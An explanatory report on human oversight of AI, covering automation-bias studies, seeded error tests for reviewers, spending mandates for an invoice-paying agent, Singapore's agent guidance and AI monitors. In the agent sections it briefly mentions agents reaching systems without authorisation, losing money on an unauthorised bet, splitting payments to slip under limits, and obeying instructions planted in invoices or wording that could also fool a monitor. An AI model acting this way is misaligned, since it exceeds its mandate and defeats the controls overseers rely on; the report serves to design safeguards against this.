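*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that showed some of the largest effects. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

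The radiologists were doing a familiar task, but no patient depended on the result. The error rate was also unrealistic, since few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time. It's unclear whether this made the radiologists perform better or worse than they would in practice. Frequent errors might have made them suspicious, but the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged them to trust the system.

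Evidence from patient care is less alarming but still serious. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. The mistake led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. The clinicians seem to have rejected the rest of the wrong diagnoses, perhaps because they knew they would have to treat the patient.

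Reviewers' stake in a task appears to affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks they had no knowledge of or interest in. All four that found no bias gave experts a task that fitted their work. Results from crowd workers may therefore not apply to an experienced claims handler, although the mammogram experiment shows that expertise alone doesn't prevent automation bias.

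Incorrect AI advice can also make professionals less accurate than they are without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect advice had this effect, while correct advice made accurate decisions ten times as likely. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, because a probability can't rise tenfold unless it starts at 10% or less.

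Studies of large language models (LLMs), the generative AI behind chatbots, give a mixed picture. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared the AI drafts that health staff used in real correspondence with those they discarded. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that staff used and 0.69 in the 1,438 that they didn't. Staff were apparently good at avoiding drafts that named the wrong patient or didn't answer the question. But some subtler errors were slightly more common in the drafts they used. For example, failing to send a patient for urgent care was 1.1 percentage points more common, a difference of one or two of the 132 drafts, which may be chance. The checker counted errors before staff edited the drafts, so staff may have corrected some of them.

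*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, checked whether doctors were copying AI-written assessments. Software did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors did not adopt the chatbot's text wholesale, but weaker evidence that they caught errors, because a few wrong suggestions could end up in the notes without making them look different overall.

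### Hiring and lending professionals and a biased AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports one of the most relevant experiments for a bank. It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well. The stakes were real but small, with average earnings of about €4 to €6.

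Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades and explanations from either a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality, or a "fair" AI, which didn't. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals were still just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one.

Professionals who decided without AI had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and Gaudeul and colleagues describe them as averse to algorithms rather than biased towards them. A discriminatory AI can therefore change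 who gets a loan even when reviewers often disagree with it, so a high override rate doesn't show that review prevents discrimination.

In later interviews with 13 of the participants, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion for quick choices based on six facts about each applicant, but doesn't show what a loan officer would do with a full file and the power to phone the applicant.

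### When people and AI do better together

Reviewers need to catch an AI's errors without changing its right answers to wrong ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

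People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The losses came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, such as approving or refusing a loan (*g* = −0.27). For tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (*g* = 0.19), but this came from only 34 results and the true effect could be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

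Whether the people or the AI were better to begin with mattered even more. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

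This gives the bank another reason to record its loan officers' accuracy before the launch. However, a bank might accept slightly worse decisions overall if its reviewers reliably stopped the few errors that do the most harm, and these averages don't show whether people do that. The experiments' results also varied widely, and most of the experiments predate the everyday use of LLMs at work.

A later trial with an LLM fits the pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an LLM improved doctors' diagnoses. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with the LLM scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so doctors using it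 had better advice available than they used. However, working alone from a tidy written summary is easier for an LLM than examining a patient.

### Does requiring human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and made an argument that can be set out in four steps:

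1. Governments let agencies use algorithms in serious decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. That condition protects the public only if the person can recognise bad outputs and correct them.
3. Research suggests that people can't do this reliably. They accept wrong advice, reject good advice and add biases of their own.
4. The condition therefore protects few people, but it makes a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to adopt and lets agencies and vendors blame the reviewer when it fails.

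Green concludes that such policies legitimise flawed systems. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system.

His third step has held up fairly well, but it depends heavily on the word "reliably". The Commission's experiment supports him, but the clinicians who rejected most of the wrong heart readings did provide some protection. The fourth step is harder to test. If a government dropped its oversight requirement, some agencies might abandon their algorithms, but others might run them with nobody watching. A flawed algorithm may also be better than the officials it replaces, in which case making it easier to adopt might not do harm.

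The main reply is that review fails because organisations design it badly. Gaube and colleagues agree that poor oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it. They propose choosing and training overseers deliberately and adding other layers, such as specialists who monitor results across many cases. Another version of this reply is that organisations should give people only the work they do better than the AI. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous credit cases.

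This reply is plausible, but it is more a plan for research than a finding, since Gaube and colleagues write that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood". Accepting it also means accepting much of Green's argument, because an organisation that says its review is well designed should be able to prove it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what organisations should do before they have that proof. For a tool that refuses people loans, Green's answer seems better: the bank should assume its reviewers catch few errors until it has measured how many.

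### Do the usual remedies help?

Explanations are the most popular remedy. In a 2025 panel of AI experts, 77% disagreed that effective oversight reduces the need for explainable AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability*. Many of them argued that reviewers who can't understand a recommendation will just approve it. The experiments are less encouraging than the expert opinion. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

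Human reviewers seem more likely to catch AI errors when the explanation makes the answer easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the whole task. If a tool reports that a contract has no discount and highlights the payment clause, a buyer can read the clause in ten seconds. If a loan tool reports that "income stability" added four points to an applicant's risk, the officer knows what influenced the score but not whether the score is right.

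The evidence is better for having reviewers record their own view before they see the tool's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. An organisation can limit the extra work by doing this only for a random sample. Suppose the bank's officers judge 600 of the 6,000 proposed refusals without seeing the tool's answer, and these are mixed with other applications so that the officers can't guess it. If they would approve 8% of the 600, but overturn only 1% of refusals when they see the tool's answer first, then seeing it changes their decision in about 7% of cases. Some of those changes will be improvements, so a senior officer should check which decision was right.

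Vaccaro and colleagues also found that confidence displays had no significant average effect, but a newer trial found a benefit. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other LLMs. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

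That result is promising, but the interval includes benefits too small to matter, and the study is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either might account for most of the benefit. The light was based on other models rather than ChatGPT's own confidence, which probably helped, but it would still turn green if all three models made the same error.

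A second human reviewer may add little, because the errors that one person misses tend to be the hard ones. If each of two reviewers catches 70% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 91% (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). But if the second reviewer catches only 20% of what the first missed, the total is 76%, and the organisation has doubled the work for a gain of six percentage points. The second reviewer should therefore look at different evidence, or at least not see the first one's verdict.

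AI can also be the second reviewer, but in one study it was worse at detecting omitted facts than added or altered ones. Fox and colleagues created medical notes with known errors and tested eight ways of asking an LLM to check them. They compared each flawed note with a correct copy and counted how often the LLM scored the flawed one lower, where guessing would give 50%. It did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when facts had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when facts had been omitted. Results improved when the LLM first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the better of two methods found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of correct notes.

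Small choices in how an organisation sets up an AI reviewer can greatly change what it finds. In *One note in three*, changing only the instructions to the AI reviewers raised the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents and asked an LLM to find them. The LLM found 50% of them when it checked one document at a time but only 2.8% in large batches, where it also reported errors that didn't exist. An organisation should test an AI reviewer with known errors, just as it would test a person.

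Reversing the roles may work better, so that the person decides and the AI checks. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) tested this with real patients at Penda, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Diagnoses were likely to be wrong in 26.5% of visits without the AI and 23.2% with it, or about one fewer for every 30 visits. However, the study compared many kinds of error, and several barely changed, such as failures to refer patients who needed more care. This arrangement improves quality but saves little labour, because people still do the work.

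### Why the override rate can't answer the question

Many organisations already record their override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. This rate is easy to collect, but it depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how often reviewers notice. The catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that reviewers detect and correct, measures the reviewers' performance separately from how often the AI is wrong.

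| | Accurate tool, careful reviewers | Poor tool, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 10% |
| Errors that get through | 0 | 900 |

Reviewers also override correct outputs, which makes the figure even harder to read. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, and they wrongly change a share *f* of correct outputs, then:

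override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

With *e* at 1%, *c* at 50% and *f* at 0.5%, the override rate is again about 1%, but half the overrides are mistakes.

A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating, because the rate alone doesn't show the cause. A fall from 4% to 1% might mean that the vendor improved the tool, that a new manager set a stricter target for speed, or that reviewers have stopped reading.

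### How to run a seeded error test

In a seeded error test, an organisation places known errors among real cases and counts how many its reviewers catch. The bank's loan officers read about 500 proposed refusals a month. A risk specialist could add five made-up cases a month, or 60 a year, in which the tool's refusal rests on a clear mistake. The software should keep these cases out of the bank's official records and send no letters about them.

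If the officers catch 42 of the 60 seeded errors, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 80% by the Wilson method, which suits small samples. This interval is too narrow if a few officers handled most of the cases, because one careless officer would then account for many of the misses. The bank would need more than 300 seeded errors to estimate the rate to within five percentage points either way. It also shouldn't rank officers on these results, because an officer who catches 7 of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

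An organisation that knows the catch rate can use the override rate to estimate how many errors get through. If officers override 1% of outputs, catch 70% of errors and never override a correct output, the tool's error rate is 1% ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4%. Officers then miss about 43 errors in every 10,000 outputs, or between 25 and 75 using the ends of the interval for the catch rate. A board can compare these figures with the number of wrong refusals it has said it will accept.

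The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as real ones. In the test by Parekh and colleagues, the LLM found 75% of absurd insertions but only 50% of statements whose meaning the researchers had reversed. People might also catch absurd errors more easily, and a test full of them would then overstate how many real errors people catch. If the officers caught only 35% of real errors, the same 1% override rate would mean that about 186 errors in 10,000 get through.

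The bank can make its planted errors more realistic by copying real ones, such as the zero incomes in the payroll incident. It can also have experts check them. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), which tests AI on financial documents, used this safeguard. Its researchers generated errors with an LLM and filtered out those that didn't fit the document. Five experts then checked the rest, limited how many each document contained, and removed changes that might have created other, unintended errors. The bank should plant omissions as well as false statements, and record how serious each error is, since catching a misspelled street name matters much less than catching a missing salary.

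The bank also needs to check the unaltered cases. Fox and colleagues checked 98 consultation notes, which medical researchers often use as correct answers, against the transcripts and found at least one significant discrepancy in every note. If the "correct" cases contain errors, the bank will count an officer's justified override as a mistake.

Reviewers who know about the test may work harder. The bank should still tell them that it plants errors, but not in which cases or when. They would probably find out anyway and resent the secrecy. It should also keep the errors rare, because planting five in 500 cases adds only one percentage point to the error rate, whereas planting fifty would keep reviewers unusually alert. If they are more careful all year because any case might be a test, the test has improved the review, but the bank can't expect the same catch rate if it stops testing.

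As a further check, a specialist can carefully redo a random sample of cases that reviewers approved before the test began. The errors in these cases are real, and the reviewers didn't know anyone would check their work. But if reviewers miss 43 errors in every 10,000 cases they approve, a sample of 200 will contain about one on average, so this check takes far more work than seeding.

A seeded error test also works badly where no single answer is clearly wrong. An applicant with a 21% risk of default may or may not repay, and a refusal can be reasonable either way. Similarly, discrimination often shows only when decisions are compared. The bank can test for it by making up pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender or nationality, and sending the two to different officers with the same recommendation to refuse. If officers overturn 12% of the refusals for men and 6%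 of those for women over several hundred pairs, their review is adding to the bias or failing to remove it.

### Time per case and agreement between reviewers

Review software usually records how long each case was open. If an officer decides on a 12-page application in 20 seconds, she can't have read it. Longer times are harder to interpret, because she may have been answering the phone. The bank can learn more by comparing the time officers spent on cases where they caught the planted error with the time they spent on cases where they missed it. If they catch most errors when they spend five minutes and few when they spend one, the bank has a good reason to give them fewer cases. If time makes no difference, they probably lack information or training.

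Human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service AI agent, according to a McKinsey finding cited in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times by an executive at the database company MongoDB. The letter suggests finding out where each check catches serious problems, where it changes what the AI proposed, and where it only adds delay. MongoDB may benefit from less review because it sells technology to companies that want to automate, but a bank that spends this much on review should still check what it achieves.

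*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that, for drafted text, researchers often use edit distance, which counts the changes between the AI's draft and the version a person sent. It measures how much reviewers changed the draft, but not whether they improved it. Deleting "not" from "do not take this with alcohol" reverses the advice, yet it counts as a smaller edit than a pointless rewrite of the greeting.

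Agreement between reviewers is also worth measuring. Suppose two officers separately review the same 100 proposed refusals, each overturns five, and they agree on 94. If each had picked five to overturn at random, they would have agreed on 90.5 on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both officers overturned the same two refusals, but for six other applicants the result depended on which officer read the file.

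Low agreement often means that the reviewers have no shared standard. When Fox and colleagues asked two AI models to grade how serious omissions were, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.18. Two models that followed written grading rules reached 0.66. The models and cases also differed, so the rules may not explain the whole improvement. The bank could give its officers written examples of refusals they should overturn, as the professionals in the Commission's experiment requested. High agreement doesn't prove that the reviews are good, because two officers who approve everything agree perfectly.

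### What internal audit should check

Internal audit shouldn't run the seeded error test itself. Its job is to find out whether the bank's evidence about its reviewers is sound. For the loan tool, an auditor could:

- Pick some overrides from the log and follow each one to the letter the applicant received.
- Compare the number of cases with the hours that reviewers had, including the busiest weeks.
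- Examine how the risk specialist chose the planted errors, who knew about them, and whether anyone removed difficult ones from the results.
- Recalculate the catch rate from the original records, and check a sample of overrides for correct outputs that reviewers changed.
- Talk to reviewers without their manager present about targets and about what happens when they disagree with the tool.
- Find out what management did after a bad result.

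The last item is easy to neglect. Suppose officers catch 30% of the tool's errors and the lending team responds by emailing them a reminder to be careful. The auditor should ask for a second test after a response like this, because a reminder doesn't give officers more time or better information. If the catch rate stays at 30% and the tool wrongly refuses 200 people a year, 140 of them will still be refused after review. The risk function should then stop using the review as a reason to lower the tool's risk rating, and the head of lending has to improve the tool, restrict it to simpler applications or switch it off.

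## How can people oversee AI agents that act on their own?

Suppose a manufacturer receives about 60 supplier invoices each working day and uses an AI agent to pay them. For each invoice, the agent opens the email, reads the document, finds the purchase order, checks that the warehouse received the goods, looks up the supplier's bank details and sends the money. Including smaller steps, the agent takes about 12 actions per invoice, or about 720 a day.

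### Why approving every action breaks down

If a clerk had to approve all 720 actions and spent 30 seconds on each, she would need six hours a day. She could pay all 60 invoices by hand in the same time, at six minutes each. The company therefore has to give up the savings or let her approve faster.

She will probably speed up anyway, because people start to press "approve" without reading after several hundred requests that were all fine. This approval by habit can be worse than automation bias, because someone with automation bias may at least look at the evidence. The AI vendor UNLESS writes that when each action needs its own approval, approving stops being a decision within a morning.

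Even a clerk who reads every request from an agent can miss harm that comes from a sequence of actions. Suppose a fraudster, posing as a steel supplier, emails to say that the supplier has changed banks. The agent updates the supplier's record, as staff do most weeks. An hour later it matches a genuine invoice for $8,000 to a genuine order, then pays the account on record. The clerk approves all three requests because each looks reasonable, and the money goes to the fraudster. To prevent this, she would have had to connect the payment with the email that prompted the change of account.

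Agents make such connections hard to see. As Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) points out, a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal. The clerk is approving steps in a plan she didn't make and may never have seen.

### How programmers supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on how people supervise agents in daily use. It analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asks for permission before each action by default but lets users switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

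Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but the figures are averages, so they don't show that the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Like an override rate, the interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions got through.

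Anthropic also looked at individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. People seemed to be less involved when the work was harder to follow. They had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, and the model sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower.

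A company can't try out a payment before sending it, the way programmers can test code before releasing it. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents as irreversible, but about one in twelve of the invoice agent's actions is a payment. Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work may take much more effort in finance, law or medicine than in programming.

Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it would benefit if there were no such rules. Its data support part of the argument, since many users stop approving each action once they feel comfortable. But the study didn't measure harm, so it can't show that watching agents and interrupting them works better than approving each action.

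### What oversight costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of a bank customer-service agent's variable running costs. Fees for using the AI model often make up another 20% to 25%. McKinsey bases these estimates on its own analysis and client work, and doesn't say how many banks they cover. The percentages exclude fixed costs, such as paying the data scientists who maintain the agent.

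Spending a high share of an agent's running costs on oversight doesn't necessarily mean a lot of supervision, because the model may be cheap. For customer onboarding at a bank, McKinsey expects specialists to review 10% to 20% of the agent's runs. Suppose each run costs $1, of which 75 cents pays for oversight, and specialists review 15% of runs. Each review then costs $5, which pays for six minutes of a specialist's time at $50 an hour. Six minutes may be enough to compare a passport with a form, but probably not to investigate where a customer's money came from.

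McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler. The manufacturer could do this by requiring suppliers to put an order number on every invoice, which would prevent many failed matches. It could also reduce the number of reviews by raising the agent's spending limit, but that would save money by accepting more risk. A manager who reports a fall in oversight costs should explain which of these changes caused it.

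### Oversight of a mandate

The manufacturer can instead decide in advance what the agent may do, and check afterwards what it did. The agent's permissions and limits are its mandate. A complete one covers:

- which tools and data the agent may use
- how much it may spend or change, both per action and in total
- which actions always need a person's approval
- what the log must record
- how many finished cases somebody will check, and how often
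- who can stop the agent.

*Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?* (Serine, 2026) divides oversight of AI agents among the three lines. The business unit defines which actions can go ahead automatically, and the risk function sets the triggers for intervention and the evidence to keep. Internal audit then traces real cases from input to action. Serine, who co-founded the AI governance vendor KLA Digital, also offers a test that costs nothing. Somebody in the business should be able to say in plain English where the system stops and a person must decide.

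An organisation also needs to write the mandate down in one place. *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a template for security teams, has one row for each workflow, listing the permissions granted and the person accountable. Without such a record, a team has to rely on software settings and people's memories to work out what its agents may do. The template cites a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS in which 39% of organisations described their use of generative AI for security work as informal, with no policy.

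Written instructions alone are not enough to keep an agent within its mandate. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had reached real systems without authorisation during tests. A risk function should therefore assume that an agent may do anything its access allows, even if its instructions forbid it. If the invoice agent's prompt tells it never to pay more than $10,000, the company is relying on the agent to obey unless the payment system also rejects larger payments from the agent's account.

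Money limits also can't prevent every kind of harm. Tech Policy Press reports that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. No payment was involved, so only narrower access to data or faster detection would have helped.

### Where an agent differs from an employee with a spending limit

Organisations already give their staff mandates of this kind. A purchasing assistant might spend up to $1,000 without asking and a department head up to $25,000, while the finance director signs for anything larger. Nobody approves each email the assistant writes to a supplier. The finance department knows how to set, audit and withdraw such limits, and it can apply most of that experience to AI agents.

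A limit on each payment works for staff partly because people are slow. A clerk who can approve $10,000 at a time might manage forty payments in a day, and a colleague would probably notice if they all went to the same supplier. An agent could make hundreds in a morning, so it needs a limit on its total payments as well.

Companies also rely on employees' common sense. A clerk who receives an invoice with the note "urgent, skip the usual checks" will probably be suspicious, while an agent may treat the note as an instruction. The agent's mandate therefore has to spell out precautions that an experienced clerk would take without being told.

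Ten copies of one agent are likely to make the same mistake, whereas ten clerks will make different ones. If each of the ten copies has a daily limit of $50,000, the company has authorised $500,000 a day, perhaps without noticing. The limit should apply to all copies together.

Finally, an employee who misuses company money can be fired or sued, which makes most people careful, but an AI agent has no job or money of its own to lose. Lichtenberg (2026) describes an agent told to exchange $10,000 for Canadian dollars that loses the money on an unauthorised bet. He writes that nobody currently has to pay the owner back. Researchers from Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind and elsewhere propose a financial protection scheme to fill this gap. Until such schemes exist, a company should limit an agent's spending to an amount the company can afford to lose.

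### A mandate for the invoice agent

On a normal day, the manufacturer wants the agent to pay 52 of the 60 invoices by itself. These total about $36,000, and the busiest day last quarter came to $46,000. The mandate might look like this:

| Rule | Setting | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Single payment | $10,000 | Accounts manager decides |
| All automatic payments in one day, across every copy of the agent | $50,000 | Payment system blocks the payment and suspends the agent |
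| Automatic payments to one supplier in seven days | $20,000 | Accounts manager decides |
| New payee or changed bank details | No automatic payment | Clerk phones the supplier on the number in the signed contract |
| Supplier records | Agent can read but not edit them | Clerk makes any changes |
| Stop condition | Daily limit reached, three rejected payments in an hour, or a gap in the log | Agent loses access to the payment system |

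The rule on bank details would have stopped the steel-supplier fraud, whatever the amount. The clerk must not use the phone number in the email, since the fraudster may have supplied that too.

Suppose the agent receives a false invoice for $90,000 from an approved supplier. The invoice exceeds the single-payment limit, so it goes to the accounts manager. But if the same amount arrives as ten invoices for $9,000, each one is below that limit, and without the daily limit the agent would pay all ten.

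If there were no other payments that day, the daily limit would let five of the ten through, for a total of $45,000. The payment system would block the sixth because it would bring the total to $54,000. If the agent had already paid $36,000 of ordinary invoices, only one of the ten would go through. The suspension matters as much as the block, because the agent could otherwise resume paying when the limit reset the next morning.

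In this case, the limit per supplier takes effect sooner. The first two payments total $18,000, and the third would bring the total to $27,000, so the third goes to the accounts manager. But a fraudster who used several approved suppliers could stay below that limit, leaving the daily total as the main protection. Even without a fraudster, an agent trying to pay a large invoice on time may split it into instalments because the smaller payments go through.

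A daily limit of $500,000 would never inconvenience anyone, but it wouldn't have stopped the ten payments. A limit of $37,000 would suspend the agent every few days, and staff would soon restart it out of habit. A limit slightly above the total paid on the busiest recent day avoids both problems, though the company will have to raise it as the business grows.

The limit also gives the board a simple estimate of the worst case to compare with its risk appetite. If somebody reviews the agent's payments every morning, a fault can cost at most about $50,000 before a person has a chance to notice, or $250,000 if reviews are weekly.

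The eight invoices that go to a person take about ten minutes each, or 80 minutes a day. The company could also have someone check five of the 52 automatic payments, chosen at random, at six minutes each. Together, these reviews would take under two hours a day, compared with six hours of hurried approvals.

Checking a sample of payments is a poor way to catch small, regular losses. Suppose the agent pays one approved supplier an extra $400 every week. A sample of five from the 52 payments made on the day of the overpayment has about a 10% chance of including it, so the company would need 23 weeks to have a 90% chance of finding the problem. By then it would have lost $9,200. Ordinary software that searches all payments for repeated invoice numbers or amounts might find the problem in the first week.

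The accounts manager and the treasurer can each stop the agent alone, and the finance director decides whether to restart it. They should stop it by cutting off its access to the payment system, not by typing a message asking it to stop. The company can also hold the agent's payments until four o'clock each afternoon, so that somebody who spots a problem at noon can still cancel them. The company should occasionally practise stopping the agent and cancelling payments, and time how long this takes.

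A mandate can also become outdated as the agent's work changes. The MongoDB executive who wrote to The Business Times about measuring oversight asked someone senior at an international bank whether an agent's permissions could adjust immediately to new circumstances. The banker called it a difficult question that needed more analysis. A simpler rule is to review the mandate whenever someone gives the agent a new tool, a new type of payment or a higher limit.

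### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore has produced some of the most specific guidance on agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, developed the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government launched at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). IMDA updated the framework on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

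Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary and covers any organisation that uses agents in the country, whether it builds or buys them. Organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. *Singapore's Framework For Agentic AI Systems* (Kok, 2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting the risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to act responsibly.

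Much of this resembles oversight by mandate. Kok says organisations should limit an agent's autonomy, tools and systems, and can make it follow a set procedure instead of planning every step itself. The manufacturer could require the agent to confirm delivery before it prepares a payment. This makes the agent less flexible but much easier to check, because any payment without a delivery record breaches the procedure.

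MAS published a more technical proposal with banks and financial technology companies on 3 July 2026, the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). It puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. No action should go ahead until the agent has declared it and the checkpoint has authorised and assessed it (Baker McKenzie, 2026). SAFR is for agents that might make payments, submit trading orders or approve credit, according to Fintech News Singapore.

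At the checkpoint, software checks each action and sends only some of them to a person. Akka, a software vendor, quotes SAFR as calling human oversight of each action "operationally impossible" at the speed and volume of agents' decisions. If the invoice agent declared an $8,000 payment to an account that had changed that morning, the checkpoint could hold the payment and show the clerk the payment and the account change together.

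Baker McKenzie stress that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't indicate what future rules will contain. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS has since released an open-source version for firms to experiment with. Firms may find SAFR useful, but they shouldn't assume that adopting it satisfies MAS.

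MAS's general Guidelines set supervisory expectations for AI agents, and MAS plans to consult the financial sector in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful, according to The Business Times.

MAS is also supporting work on agents that belong to customers. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* describes a proposed "Know Your Agent" protocol, which would help a bank establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate before deciding which transactions to allow. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised people not to give personal agents the logins to their financial accounts. Companies have a similar reason to give an agent its own account. If the invoice agent used the clerk's login, the log couldn't show which of them had made a payment.

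### Should AI check AI?

An AI monitor could read all 720 of the invoice agent's actions and might connect the changed bank details with the payment made an hour later. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, argues for automated systems that watch agents as they work and either halt them or alert a person when something looks wrong. Because agents act directly, a review the next day may come too late.

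SiliconANGLE's opinion article *It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) calls it a "comforting fiction" that people can supervise AI one decision at a time. The argument is strong for the systems it covers, such as those for fraud detection and trading, which make millions of decisions per second. But a company with 60 invoices a day still has time to have a person check the unusual ones.

The main objection is that the agent and the monitor may make the same mistakes. If both use the same model, an ambiguous invoice that misleads one will probably mislead the other. Using a different developer's model for the monitor should help, but it may have been trained on much of the same text. The monitor reads the same documents as the agent, so wording that tricks the agent could trick the monitor too.

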